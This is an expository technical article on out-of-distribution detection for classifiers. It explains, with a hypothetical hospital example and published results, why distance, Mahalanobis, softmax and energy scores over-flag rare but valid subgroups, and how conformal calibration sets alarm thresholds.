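# Detecting inputs unlike the training data, and why detectors err on rare subgroups

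## What it means to flag an input as unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of spotting, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that differ from the data the model was trained on. It is needed because predictive models return an answer for any input they receive. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs will label an airplane as one or the other. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that it may do so with high confidence if the airplane happens to share the features that distinguish the two animals.

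Medical AI models can be measurably less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* compares such models with human practitioners. Within the country or city where a model was developed, the models were right 82.9% of the time and the practitioners 77.3%. Elsewhere, the models' accuracy fell to 74.1%, not significantly different from the practitioners' 76.3%. Most of the clinicians in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to compare their patient with the model's training population before relying on its advice, and a detector automates a version of that comparison.

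Flagging an input as unlike the training data means comparing it with the *training distribution*, the process assumed to have generated that data. An input drawn from this distribution is *in-distribution*. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is one that the process would never or almost never produce.

### From record to flag

A hypothetical hospital trained a model on 10,000 past stays to predict which intensive-care patients will return to intensive care, or die, after discharge. Only 200 of those stays belonged to patients under 30. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) tested detectors for the same prediction task on real records from Amsterdam University Medical Centers.

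When a new patient record arrives, with an age, a heart rate, laboratory values and a list of drugs, the detector gives it a single number, the *score*, which is higher the more unusual the record is. The system then compares the score with a *threshold*. If the score is above the threshold, the system flags the record and withholds the model's prediction. Otherwise, the doctor gets the prediction. *MARVEL* (2026), a method for images, likewise scores each image, compares the score with a threshold, and then assigns a class label only if the image passes.

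After flagging an input, the system can give no answer (rejection) or pass the case to a person (deferral). Deferral is not always safer. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) stresses that the expert's prediction might also be wrong. If the system flags a patient's record unnecessarily, the expert may give a worse prediction than the system would have.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe three places for the detector. It can be a filter before the model that uses only the input, a check after the model that also uses the model's output, or part of the model itself, with "no answer" as one of the possible outputs. A filter works with any model, including one already in use, but it does not use information about the model's mistakes.

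To set the threshold, designers usually need a *calibration set*, which is in-distribution data held out from training. They often choose the value that 95% of the calibration scores fall below, so the detector flags about one ordinary input in twenty. Those flags may be spread unevenly across groups. Suppose the hospital calibrates on 1,000 records, 20 of them from patients under 30, and 50 records exceed the threshold. If 15 of those 50 are from patients under 30, the *flag rate*, the share of a group's inputs that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly, is 75% for that group and under 4% for everyone else, even though the overall rate is 5%.

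A *false alarm* is a flag on an input the designers wanted the detector to accept. A *miss* is a failure to flag an input they wanted it to catch. Both definitions depend on what the designers wanted, and the literature is less settled on that than its terms suggest.

### Five ways for a record to be a problem

A patient whose disease did not exist when the hospital gathered its data is a new kind of input. Zadorozhny and colleagues tested detectors on COVID-19 patients as an example. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random input it should flag higher than a random input it should accept (0.5 is guessing). Their best detector exceeded 0.90 and three others exceeded 0.70. A new disease is a bigger problem when the model's task is to name the disease, because the right answer is not among the possible outputs. A model can give a high-confidence prediction for a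 tumour type absent from its training data, according to *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*.

A 24-year-old recovering from ordinary pneumonia is a rare but valid input, because the hospital has always admitted such patients, though seldom. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes a similar case in images, a genuine handwritten 5 so oddly shaped that the classifier read it as a 0. The detector flagged it because it lay in a sparse region of the data. The flag was useful because the classifier was wrong, but it would have discarded a correct answer if the classifier had read the digit correctly.

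Suppose a clerk types 27 for a patient aged 72. Each value in the record is unremarkable by itself, but the age does not fit the drugs and the kidney function. The record is an *inconsistent* input, meaning that it has a feature value outside the interval expected from its other features, given the training data. An inconsistent record may well be in-distribution, and Seedat, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Data-SUITE*, built their method to flag records of this kind. The method could also flag a correct record of a 27-year-old with failing kidneys. Consistency checks flag a different set of records from ordinary outlier detectors. Huynh, Berrevoets and colleagues (2024), in *DAGnosis*, set three outlier detectors to flag as many census records as their own consistency check did. The consistency check flagged only 35 to 45% of the records that each detector flagged.

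The mix of patients can also change without any individual record being new. For example, a university might open next door and raise the share of patients under 30 from 2% to 15%. A detector that scores one record at a time may miss this change, because it shows up only across many records.

Finally, the model can be wrong about a typical patient. It might predict a safe discharge for a 68-year-old whose record resembles hundreds in the training data, only for the patient to return two days later. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a safety monitor should target errors, and that unfamiliarity is a poor proxy for them. In one of their examples, brightening a set of photographs by a factor of two lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that flagged every brightened photograph would discard about four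 correct answers for each wrong one, and would miss the errors on unaltered photographs.

Most research on detectors mainly targets wholly new kinds of input. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, calls this semantic shift and distinguishes it from covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same, as with a new scanner or a brighter photograph. Many benchmarks include covariate shifts too, though Li and colleagues object that users would often rather have a model that copes with a new scanner than one that merely reports it. Inconsistent records need separate tools. Hendrickx and colleagues place errors on typical inputs under ambiguity rejection, which they distinguish from novelty rejection. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the best strategy has to trade off detecting model errors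 against detecting inputs unlike the training data, so one rule cannot do both perfectly.

There is no agreement on whether a detector should flag rare but valid inputs. Zadorozhny and colleagues list "any diagnosis underrepresented in training data" among the groups that a good detector ought to flag, but in the same paper they warn that new patients from a minority class can be "mistakenly flagged" although they are an essential part of the data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) avoids this tension by defining novelty rejection to cover any region with "little or no training data", which puts rare and foreign inputs in the same category. Either approach can be reasonable. Flagging 24-year-olds and sending them to a doctor protects them if the model is unreliable for their age group, but needlessly withholds a prediction if the model works well for them. Choosing between the two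 requires evidence about the model's accuracy on young patients, because the detector's score does not measure it.

### Why some regions hold few training examples

*Data coverage* is how densely the training sample fills a region of the input space. It can be low for two separate reasons.

One reason a type of patient may be missing, even from a fair sample, is that samples are finite. Suppose the hospital drew its 10,000 stays fairly, one in 200 of its patients under 30 has a certain blood disorder, and these young patients make up one in 10,000 of all patients. The expected number in the sample is one, and the chance of there being none is about 37%. Suresh and Guttag (2019) write in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that a model will probably be less robust for a group that forms 5% of the population, even if the sample matches the true distribution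 exactly. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Bias in Data*, use pregnant patients as their example and add that balancing a sample by age does not balance the ages of the pregnant patients in it, because there may be proportionately fewer pregnant people over 40.

The other reason is biased collection. Suresh and Guttag note that data from smartphone apps under-represent older and poorer people, and data on a disease may cover only patients whom doctors thought ill enough to screen. Shahbazi and colleagues observe that most analysts work with "found data", whose collection they did not control.

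Children, for example, are underrepresented in public medical imaging datasets. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026) reports that of 512,608 entries with age information, 6,026, or just over 1%, involved children. Children are about 22% of the US population, but they have fewer scans, so comparing with the population overstates the bias. Their share of imaging examinations is a fairer comparison. An earlier version of the study, *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025), put that share at 4% in seven US health systems. Even by that measure, the public datasets include less than a third of the children they should.

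More data from the same source will slowly fill gaps left by chance, but not gaps created by the collection method. Biased collection also makes it less clear what counts as a correct flag. If the hospital's database excluded students treated at a campus clinic, then a student is strictly outside the training distribution, even if he is an ordinary patient. A detector that flags him is correct about the data, but a hospital that wants to serve students would consider the flag a false alarm.

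### Small groups and sparse regions

Whether a detector flags the members of a small subgroup depends on where their records lie in the space of features. A *subgroup* is a part of the population that shares an attribute, recorded or not, such as an age band, a hospital or a skin tone. Its size is the number of members it has, whereas sparsity is how far apart records lie, so the records of a small subgroup can be close together and those of a large one far apart.

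Suppose that 150 of the hospital's 200 young patients stayed one night after the same planned spinal operation. Their records would be nearly alike, so the next such patient would have close neighbours and could get a low score from a detector that measures distance to neighbours. There might be 2,500 patients over 80, but their records could still be scattered because each patient has a different combination of heart disease, cancer, kidney failure and drugs. A new 85-year-old patient could easily be far from all of them.

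Counting therefore finds some gaps and misses others. *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (2023) says a dataset covers a subgroup if it holds at least some minimum number of its members, for example 50. Its method searches for combinations of attributes that have too few members even though every broader group containing them has enough. The hospital might have 200 patients under 30 and 400 on dialysis, but only nine who are both. The method works only if someone has recorded the attributes, and even a group with enough members may be thinly spread over dozens of laboratory values. With very many features, data are normally sparse. Guérin and colleagues cite a result that, for images, even ordinary test data lie outside the region that the training examples span.

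### Rare or foreign

Scores come in a handful of families:

- Confidence scores treat an input as unusual when the model is unsure which label to give it.
- Distance scores measure how far it lies from training examples, or from the centre of each class.
- Density scores estimate how probable it is under a statistical model of the training data.
- Reconstruction scores compress the input, rebuild it, and measure the error, which tends to be large for patterns absent from training.
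- Isolation scores count how many random cuts through the data it takes to separate the input from everything else; fewer cuts mean a more unusual input.

The families of detection methods have not performed equally well on hospital records. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested many methods based on a model's uncertainty, and almost all failed to identify out-of-distribution patients convincingly. Zadorozhny and colleagues therefore recommend density methods for such data.

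None of the families directly measures whether a record came from somewhere other than the training distribution. Li and colleagues make this objection most clearly about density, which looks like the principled choice. A record's probability under the training distribution measures how rare the record is there. Judging whether it came from somewhere else also requires knowing how often other sources produce records like it, and the training data don't contain that information.

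A patient with a new disease could have measurements similar to those of the young patient with the blood disorder, whose type the sample had a 37% chance of leaving out. Both records would then fall in the same empty region and might get the same high score. Only the patient with the blood disorder belongs to the training distribution, but the sample provides no way to tell the two apart. A threshold high enough to accept her record would also accept the other patient's. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) describes opposite errors occurring together, with detectors treating samples of rare classes as foreign while models assign foreign samples to the common classes.

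Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, work out how much of this difficulty is unavoidable. Perfect detection is impossible if the training distribution and the foreign one can produce the same inputs. Even if they can't, no algorithm works in every case, because infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite sample. It helps to assume that a gap of known minimum width separates valid inputs from foreign ones. A detector can then accept everything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. This detector never accepts a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as the sample grows. But without a limit on how widely the valid inputs spread, nobody can say in advance how large a sample is enough. Until the sample is large enough, all the false alarms fall on valid inputs that have no training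 example nearby.

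## How detector scores behave where training data are sparse

Designers rarely know how much valid inputs differ from foreign ones. They choose a score and a threshold, and the score depends on how many training examples resemble the input. Four widely used scores are distance to the nearest training examples, Mahalanobis distance to a class, softmax confidence and energy. By all four, valid inputs from thinly sampled groups tend to look more foreign. The reasons differ between scores, and more training data removes only some of them.

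### Distance to the nearest examples

The k-nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an input to its kth closest training example. For images, designers usually measure this distance in a neural network's features, not in raw pixels.

A short calculation gives its dependence on data coverage. Let n be the sample size, p the density of the training distribution around the input, and d the number of dimensions. A ball of radius r around the input then contains roughly $n\,p\,r^d$ examples, leaving out a constant that depends only on d. The kth neighbour lies where that count reaches k, so its distance is

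$$r_k \approx \left(\frac{k}{n\,p}\right)^{1/d}$$

Suppose the hospital describes each patient with four features, and the tenth-nearest neighbour of a typical 70-year-old is 0.5 units away. The density around a typical 24-year-old is one-sixteenth as high. With four features, the distance to the tenth neighbour grows by the fourth root of 16, so it doubles to 1.0 units. A detector with a threshold of 0.9 accepts the older patient and flags the younger one, though each is ordinary for their age.

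Sixteen times as many records would halve both distances, to 0.25 and 0.5, but the 24-year-old's score would still be twice the 70-year-old's. If the hospital then lowered its threshold to keep flagging 5% of ordinary patients, the flags would fall on the same sparse regions. With the extra data, the hospital could instead keep its threshold at 0.9. Both valid patients would then score well below it, while a foreign input at least 0.95 units from every valid patient would still score above it, however large the sample grew.

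When data have many features, the distance between neighboring records changes little with density. With 20 features, reducing the density to one-sixteenth increases that distance by only 15%, and halving the distance would take about a million times as many records. Even a 15% increase can push a record past the detector's threshold, however, because distances between ordinary records also vary little when there are many features.

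The score from a k-nearest-neighbour detector also depends on k. If a hospital's training data include only nine dialysis patients under 30, the tenth-nearest neighbour of a new patient in that group must come from outside it, even if all nine are nearly identical to the new patient. With k = 10, the score then measures how far the group is from other patients.

The formula does not account for the fact that a neural network learns its features mostly from common classes. According to *MARVEL*, the features of rare classes tend to be sparse, unevenly stretched and pulled towards the directions that distinguish common classes, so distances to them are unstable.

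### Distance to the centre of a class

Mahalanobis distance summarises each class by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The squared distance of an input x from the class is

$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

Dividing by the covariance measures each feature relative to how much it varies. A heart rate 20 beats above average adds much more to the score if heart rates in the class hardly vary than if they vary widely. With several classes, the score is the distance to the closest class.

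Take a single class whose members follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in 10 dimensions. If the hospital knew the true mean and covariance, the expected squared distance of a new member would be exactly 10. In practice it has to estimate both from n examples, and the expectation becomes

$$E[D^2] = d\,\frac{(n+1)(n-1)}{n\,(n-d-2)}$$

The expected squared distance of a new example from the same class is about 10.1 with 1,000 training examples and about 16.6 with 30. The 30 training examples average only 9.7, so their own distances don't reveal the problem. A small part of the excess comes from error in the estimated mean. Most comes from the estimated covariance, because the 30 examples happen to vary less than the class does in some directions, and dividing by an underestimated variance inflates a new example's distance. With 15 training examples, the expected squared distance is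 about 50. With 11 or 12 it is infinite, and with 10 or fewer the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the score cannot be computed.

These averages lead to many false alarms when the estimates come from few examples. A threshold of 18.3 would flag 5% of valid members if the hospital knew the true parameters. It flags just over 5% with estimates from 1,000 examples, and about a third with estimates from 30.

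A common fix is to estimate one covariance matrix from all the classes together, while keeping a separate mean for each. Suppose the class of 30 is pooled with a class of 1,000 that has the same true covariance. The expected squared distance for a new member of the small class falls from 16.6 to about 10.4. Most of the remaining excess over 10 comes from error in the estimated mean, which pooling does not reduce.

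Pooling also assumes that the classes have the same covariance. If the small class has twice the variance of the large one in every direction, its new members' scores average about 20 under the shared matrix, which is worse than under the class's own poorly estimated matrix. More examples of the large class would not help. If the small class instead has less variance than the shared matrix implies, the detector accepts foreign inputs that lie too far from the class to belong to it.

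Pooling classes to estimate a shared covariance does not help if all the classes together have too few points for the number of dimensions. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated two classes in 2,000 dimensions, about as many features as a standard image network produces in its last layers. With 1,000 points per class, the shared-covariance score separated valid points from foreign ones no better than chance (AUROC about 0.5). Local Outlier Factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, exceeded 0.8 on the same data. With 10,000 points per class, the two methods performed similarly.

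Estimating a separate covariance for each class takes even more data. In another simulation with 2,000 dimensions, Maciejewski and colleagues fitted a single class to 5,000 points. Inputs unlike the training data were distinguishable only if their distance exceeded 62, compared with 50 when the class was fitted to 20,000 points. With the true parameters, a typical valid point would have a distance of about 45.

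Their tests on real images gave less consistent results than the simulations. The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with 5,000 training images per category. Sharing the covariance greatly reduced the gap between the distances of training images and those of new valid images, with a statistic for the difference falling from 40.1 to 8.8 on average over the classes. But the AUROC for detecting photographs from other categories also fell, from 0.859 to 0.782, and plain Euclidean distance did better than either, at 0.874. For pictures of house numbers, sharing raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.893 to 0.911. No version of the distance was best in every test, and correcting the estimate for valid inputs evidently does not ensure that the detector separates them better from foreign ones.

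### Confidence and energy

A neural-network classifier with K classes computes one number per class, its logits $f_1,\dots,f_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{f_y}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The model's confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and one minus the confidence serves as the unusualness score. The energy score uses the same logits without normalising them:

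$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{f_j}$$

Logits of 5, 1 and 1 give a confidence of 96.5%, and so do logits of 2, −2 and −2, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Energy also depends on their overall size. It is −5.0 for the first input and −2.0 for the second, so by that score the second input is more unusual.

Class imbalance raises the softmax score of rare-class members even when the classifier is perfect. Suppose the hospital trains a model to choose between two diagnoses, and 98% of patients have one and 2% have the other. One patient with the rare diagnosis has test results that are 49 times as probable under that diagnosis as under the common one. This evidence exactly cancels the 49-to-1 difference in frequency, so the correct confidence is 50%, the lowest possible with two classes. For a patient with the common diagnosis and equally strong evidence for it, the correct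 confidence is 99.96%.

The model's 50% is correct, because half of all patients with the first set of results have the common diagnosis. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would not change it. The error is treating uncertainty between two known diagnoses as a sign that the patient is unlike the training data.

Energy would also be higher for the rare diagnosis if each logit were the logarithm of how often an input and a label occur together in the training distribution. Energy would then measure how rare the input is overall. If two patients were equally typical of their diagnoses, the one with the rare diagnosis would score about 3.9 higher, because the common diagnosis is 49 times as frequent and the natural logarithm of 49 is about 3.9. Ordinary training does not give the logits this meaning because it constrains only the differences between them, so part of the energy score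 is an accident of training.

Where there are no training examples at all, confidence can instead be too high. Suppose a two-class model with linear logits gives an input logits that differ by 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence. Moving the input twice as far from the decision boundary doubles the difference to 4 and raises the confidence to 98%. Confidence keeps rising with distance from the boundary, even far from the training data, so a detector that uses confidence as its score rates a foreign input far from the boundary as more ordinary than a valid input near it.

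### Rare classes and foreign inputs

A training set is long-tailed if a few classes have most of the examples and many classes have very few. To study how this affects detectors, researchers remove images from standard datasets. CIFAR10-LT, a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, has 5,000 images in its largest class and 50 in its smallest.

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, sorted the errors of three detectors on this set by class. The valid images the detectors flagged came disproportionately from rare classes. The classifier had assigned most of the foreign images they accepted to common classes. Earlier work had concentrated on the false alarms. Liu and colleagues traced both kinds of error to how a classifier divides feature space, with a large region for common classes and a small one for rare classes.

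Their analysis compares two probabilities that an input x belongs to any of the known classes. One, $P(\text{in}\mid x)$, is what a detector learns from the imbalanced data. The other, $P_{\text{bal}}(\text{in}\mid x)$, is what it would learn if every class were equally common. The derivation starts from the probability of each class y. Going from the imbalanced to the balanced case means dividing that probability by the class's frequency $P(y)$ and multiplying by a correction factor $\gamma_y(x)$. Summing over the classes gives

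$$P_{\text{bal}}(\text{in}\mid x)=\beta(x)\,P(\text{in}\mid x), \qquad \beta(x)=\sum_y \gamma_y(x)\,\frac{P(y\mid x,\text{in})}{P(y)}$$

Here $P(y\mid x,\text{in})$ is the classifier's softmax probability. With K equally common classes, γ is 1/K and β is 1, so nothing changes. With imbalanced classes, β is large for inputs that the classifier assigns to a rare class, so the learned detector underestimates how likely they are to be valid. β is small for inputs that the classifier assigns to a common class, so the detector overestimates how likely those are to be valid. Foreign inputs tend to be assigned to common classes.

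In the two-diagnosis example with γ fixed at one half, β is about 22.6 if the model gives the rare diagnosis a probability of 90%, and about 0.76 if it gives the common diagnosis 99%. β is correctly above 1 for the rare diagnosis and below 1 for the common one, but 22.6 cannot be right, because multiplying it by any $P(\text{in}\mid x)$ above about 4% gives a "probability" greater than 1. So γ has to vary with the input, but the theory includes no rule for how.

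Liu and colleagues let the network learn γ during training, with a penalty for results above 1. On CIFAR10-LT, this raised the AUROC from 0.901 to 0.922, whereas a constant γ lowered it slightly, to 0.898. When the detector's threshold was set to accept 95% of valid images, the learned γ reduced the share of foreign images it missed from 33% to 30%. The same correction reduced this share from 34% to 32% for an energy detector and from 43% to 40% for a Mahalanobis detector. These gains are modest for a method aimed at the cause of the problem.

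It is also debatable whether β is a bias. If rare diagnoses are as rare among new patients as they were in training, an accurate uncorrected detector makes the fewest errors in total, though it makes more of them on patients with rare diagnoses. The correction is worth making if the designers care about each class equally. The benchmark's test sets contain equal numbers of every class, which favours the correction.

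### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Much of the later progress comes from using data from outside the training set. In *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025) started with networks pre-trained on a large, separate image collection. They then built a graph linking each image to those most similar to it, and refined each image's features by mixing in those of its neighbours. They compared this method with three of the standard scores, computed on networks with the same pre-training. The table gives the AUROC, followed by the share of out-of-distribution images missed when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution ones.

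| Score | CIFAR10-LT (10 classes) | CIFAR100-LT (100 classes) | ImageNet-LT (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.941; 23% | 0.790; 59% | 0.723; 85% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.929; 29% | 0.749; 67% | 0.689; 86% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.902; 56% | 0.726; 77% | 0.707; 78% |
| Graph method | 0.974; 11% | 0.851; 50% | 0.748; 82% |

Softmax confidence had a higher AUROC than either distance score on all three sets, even though it is biased against rare classes. On ImageNet-LT, however, neighbour distance missed the fewest foreign images, fewer even than the graph method. All four scores missed more than three-quarters of these images, so none would offer much protection with that many classes.

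On CIFAR10-LT, Udayangani and colleagues found that adding the graph to a pre-trained network raised the AUROC from 0.914 to 0.963, but adding it to a network trained from scratch lowered the AUROC from 0.898 to 0.843. Adjusting the pre-trained features to the new data raised the pre-trained network's score further, to 0.974. The method also links test images to one another, so it relies on having a batch of new cases. This is a drawback for hospitals, where patients often arrive one at a time.

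*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* treats the two kinds of error separately. One part of the training pulls images of the same rare class together and away from foreign images, and another pushes foreign images away from common classes. The method also selects foreign training images by whether they resemble rare classes, common classes or neither, whereas earlier methods picked them at random. On CIFAR100-LT, this selection raised the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.753. Gradually strengthening the pull and push, by an amount set for each class, raised it further to 0.761.

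On ImageNet-LT, its AUROC was 0.789, the best of the methods compared, but a threshold that caught 95% of foreign images also flagged 73% of valid ones. The paper calls this second figure FPR95, an abbreviation the other studies use for misses. On the two CIFAR sets, its AUROCs are not directly comparable with those of the graph method, because the two studies used different foreign images for training. One competing method scored 0.929 on CIFAR10-LT in the graph study and 0.910 in this one.

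The July 2026 paper *MARVEL* argues that such methods struggle because they tie detection to classification, and so confuse a shortage of data with genuine novelty. Its method handles the two tasks separately. Three classifiers share one set of features, with one favouring common classes, one balanced and one favouring rare classes. A fourth component only distinguishes valid images from foreign ones, which it learns to do from everyday photographs.

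The paper tested this on medical images in which the most common class had 50 times as many training examples as the rarest. When the valid images were photographs of the retina, the detector identified everyday photographs perfectly and artificially degraded images with an AUROC of 0.958. For images of retinal diseases absent from training, its AUROC was only 0.599, compared with 0.587 for the next best method, and it missed 91% of these images at the threshold that accepted 95% of valid images.

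The explanation for these errors is therefore more convincing than the proposed fix. Liu and colleagues' count of errors by class directly supports the explanation. But the dedicated component barely helped with unseen diseases, where scarcity and novelty look alike. This is unsurprising because it was trained on everyday photographs, which show what is not a retina but not which retinal diseases are missing. The training set also had only 846 images for 16 diseases.

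### What finite samples can guarantee

Learning theory can show whether any algorithm could do better. A problem is usually called learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, can with high probability come as close as desired to the lowest possible error rate. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) derived a condition that every learnable detection problem must meet, and used it to prove that detection is not learnable in several settings. Some of the assumptions behind those proofs may fail in practice, and Fang also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in several practical settings.

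Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a share α of inputs is foreign, and nothing is known about valid and foreign inputs except that they never coincide, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α). With 10% foreign inputs, this limit is 9%, while a system that accepts everything is wrong 10% of the time. Without further assumptions, a detector can therefore guarantee an improvement of at most one percentage point, which hardly justifies building it.

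Assuming a known gap between valid and foreign inputs helps, and so does assuming that the density of valid inputs is smooth. If the density cannot change faster than some known rate, it must fall gradually to zero before the region of foreign inputs begins. An algorithm can then estimate the density from the sample and accept only regions where the estimate is high enough. This works even if valid and foreign inputs come arbitrarily close together. As with a known gap, the algorithm raises false alarms in regions where valid inputs are sparse until the sample is large enough, and the required sample size cannot be determined in advance without a limit on how widely valid inputs spread.

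A detector can reject most new valid inputs even when it correctly assumes that valid inputs fill a convex region, meaning that anything on the straight line between two valid inputs is also valid. The natural detector under this assumption accepts everything inside the tightest convex boundary around the training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a disk with, say, 99.9% of the valid inputs spread along its edge. A boundary drawn through any finite number of points on the edge cuts inside the circle everywhere except at those points, so the detector rejects virtually every new input on the edge, however many training examples it has seen.

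Even the positive results guarantee little for small groups, because they concern the average error. Patients under 30 make up 2% of the hospital's patients, so a detector could wrongly flag half of them, and nobody else, and still meet a 1% target for false alarms. It could flag every member of a group that makes up one patient in 10,000 and still meet the target. The hospital would need about 30,000 records to have a 95% chance of including even one example of such a group.

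### Less accurate and too confident

A false alarm on a rare patient costs little if the withheld prediction was likely to be wrong. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, provide the most direct evidence on how often it would be. They define the atypicality of an input as

$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(x \mid y)$$

Under one definition, an input is atypical if it is improbable under every class, including its own. The probabilities are estimated by fitting a Gaussian to each class, with a shared covariance, using features from the network's second-to-last layer. This makes the measure closely related to the Mahalanobis score. The atypicality of a class is defined separately, as the negative logarithm of its frequency.

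They then divided test inputs into equal-sized groups by atypicality and compared the model's confidence with its accuracy in each. As atypicality rose, accuracy fell steadily and the model became increasingly overconfident. The pattern held for image and text classifiers trained on balanced data, for rare classes in imbalanced data, and for a language model that sorted news articles, film reviews and questions. It also held among inputs with similar confidence. If two patients each got a prediction with 90% confidence, the prediction for the more atypical patient would be less likely to be right.

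Yuksekgonul and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple model that weights each feature and adds up the results. If the features are Gaussian and have weak effects, the model is overconfident on average. This overconfidence grows with the input's distance from the centre of the data, and it differs more between typical and atypical inputs when the sample is smaller. Intuitively, the estimated weights contain errors, and an unusual patient's extreme feature values multiply those errors, pushing the predicted probability too far towards 0 or 1.

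Overconfidence on rare classes is compatible with the two-diagnosis example, in which the model's confidence was too low for the patient with the rare diagnosis to pass. A prediction made with 50% confidence is still overconfident if such predictions are right 30% of the time. The model also assigns many members of rare classes to a common class with high confidence. A softmax detector can therefore flag one patient with a rare diagnosis whom the model would have diagnosed correctly, and accept another whom the model has confidently misdiagnosed.

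The accuracy gap persists in newer methods designed for imbalanced data. Udayangani and colleagues' graph method nearly closed it on CIFAR10-LT, but on ImageNet-LT it correctly classified 65% of images from the more common half of classes and 38% from the rarer half. *Refined Separate Class Learning* reports accuracies of 63% on common classes and 23% on rare ones for CIFAR100-LT. Because both methods misclassify most rare-class images, a flag on such an image would, on average, withhold a wrong answer more often than a right one. But these accuracies cover whole classes, so they don't show whether the flagged images are the ones the model got wrong.

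Atypicality can also help correct a model's predictions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjusted a model's probabilities according to how atypical each input was, and added a correction for each class. They tested this on a skin-condition classifier without giving the method any information about skin tone. Its lowest accuracy for any skin-tone group was 69%, while the highest that two standard adjustments achieved for any group was 63%. One of these used skin-tone labels to adjust each group separately, but it had only 555 calibration images for the two darkest skin tones, compared with 1,950 for the two lightest. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that such small samples limited its accuracy.

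## How a small calibration sample makes the alarm threshold unreliable

Designers set the alarm threshold from a small number of held-out calibration records, so a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary patients may flag 2% or 10%. The likely error depends on the number of records and hardly at all on the detector, so designers can calculate the risk in advance.

### From held-out scores to a p-value

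Suppose the hospital scores a calibration set of 1,000 records that weren't used to train the detector. Detectors tend to give training examples lower scores than new ones, as in the Mahalanobis example, so a threshold based on training scores would flag far too many new patients.

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn held-out scores into guarantees about error rates. For outlier detection, it gives each new record a *conformal p-value*. If the n calibration scores are $S_1,\dots,S_n$ and the new record scores S, then

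$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S\}}{n+1}$$

If 24 of the 1,000 calibration records score at least as high as a new patient, the patient's p-value is 25/1,001, or about 0.025. The detector flags the patient if p is at most α, the target false-alarm rate. If α is 5%, the threshold is the 50th-highest calibration score.

The guarantee requires the new record and the calibration records to be *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probability distribution. This holds when all the records are independent draws from one training distribution, but not when some were collected before a university opened next door and others after.

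If the records are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new record is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. Its p-value is its rank from the top divided by n + 1. The false-alarm rate, which is the chance that p is at most α, is therefore k/(n + 1), where k is α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number. This rate can't exceed α, and *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) uses the same expression as a lower limit to show that the rate is very close to the target. With 1,000 calibration records and a 5% target, the rate is 4.995%. With 19 records it is exactly 5%, and the detector flags a patient only if the patient's score is higher than all 19 calibration scores. With 18 records, k is zero and the detector never flags anyone.

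The false-alarm guarantee holds however poor the score is, so it does not limit how many foreign inputs the detector misses. A detector that assigned random scores would have the same false-alarm rate but would catch only 5% of foreign inputs.

The threshold is also reliable only if the calibration data are clean. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that hidden outliers usually push the false-alarm rate well below its target. Suppose the hospital sets its threshold at the 50th-highest of 1,000 calibration scores, for a target of 5%, but 20 of the records are foreign and outscore all the others. The threshold is then the 30th-highest valid score, so the detector flags about 3% of valid patients and misses more foreign ones. Conversely, if the hospital deletes its 20 highest-scoring records as suspected errors, but they belong to valid patients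 with rare conditions, the false-alarm rate rises to about 7%.

### The rate at one hospital

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that the hospital might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) calls this marginal validity and contrasts it with validity for the one calibration set a user has. If a thousand hospitals each drew their own calibration set, their false-alarm rates would average 5% or slightly less. But each hospital would keep its threshold for months or years, and those with an unlucky calibration set would have a rate above 5% for all that time.

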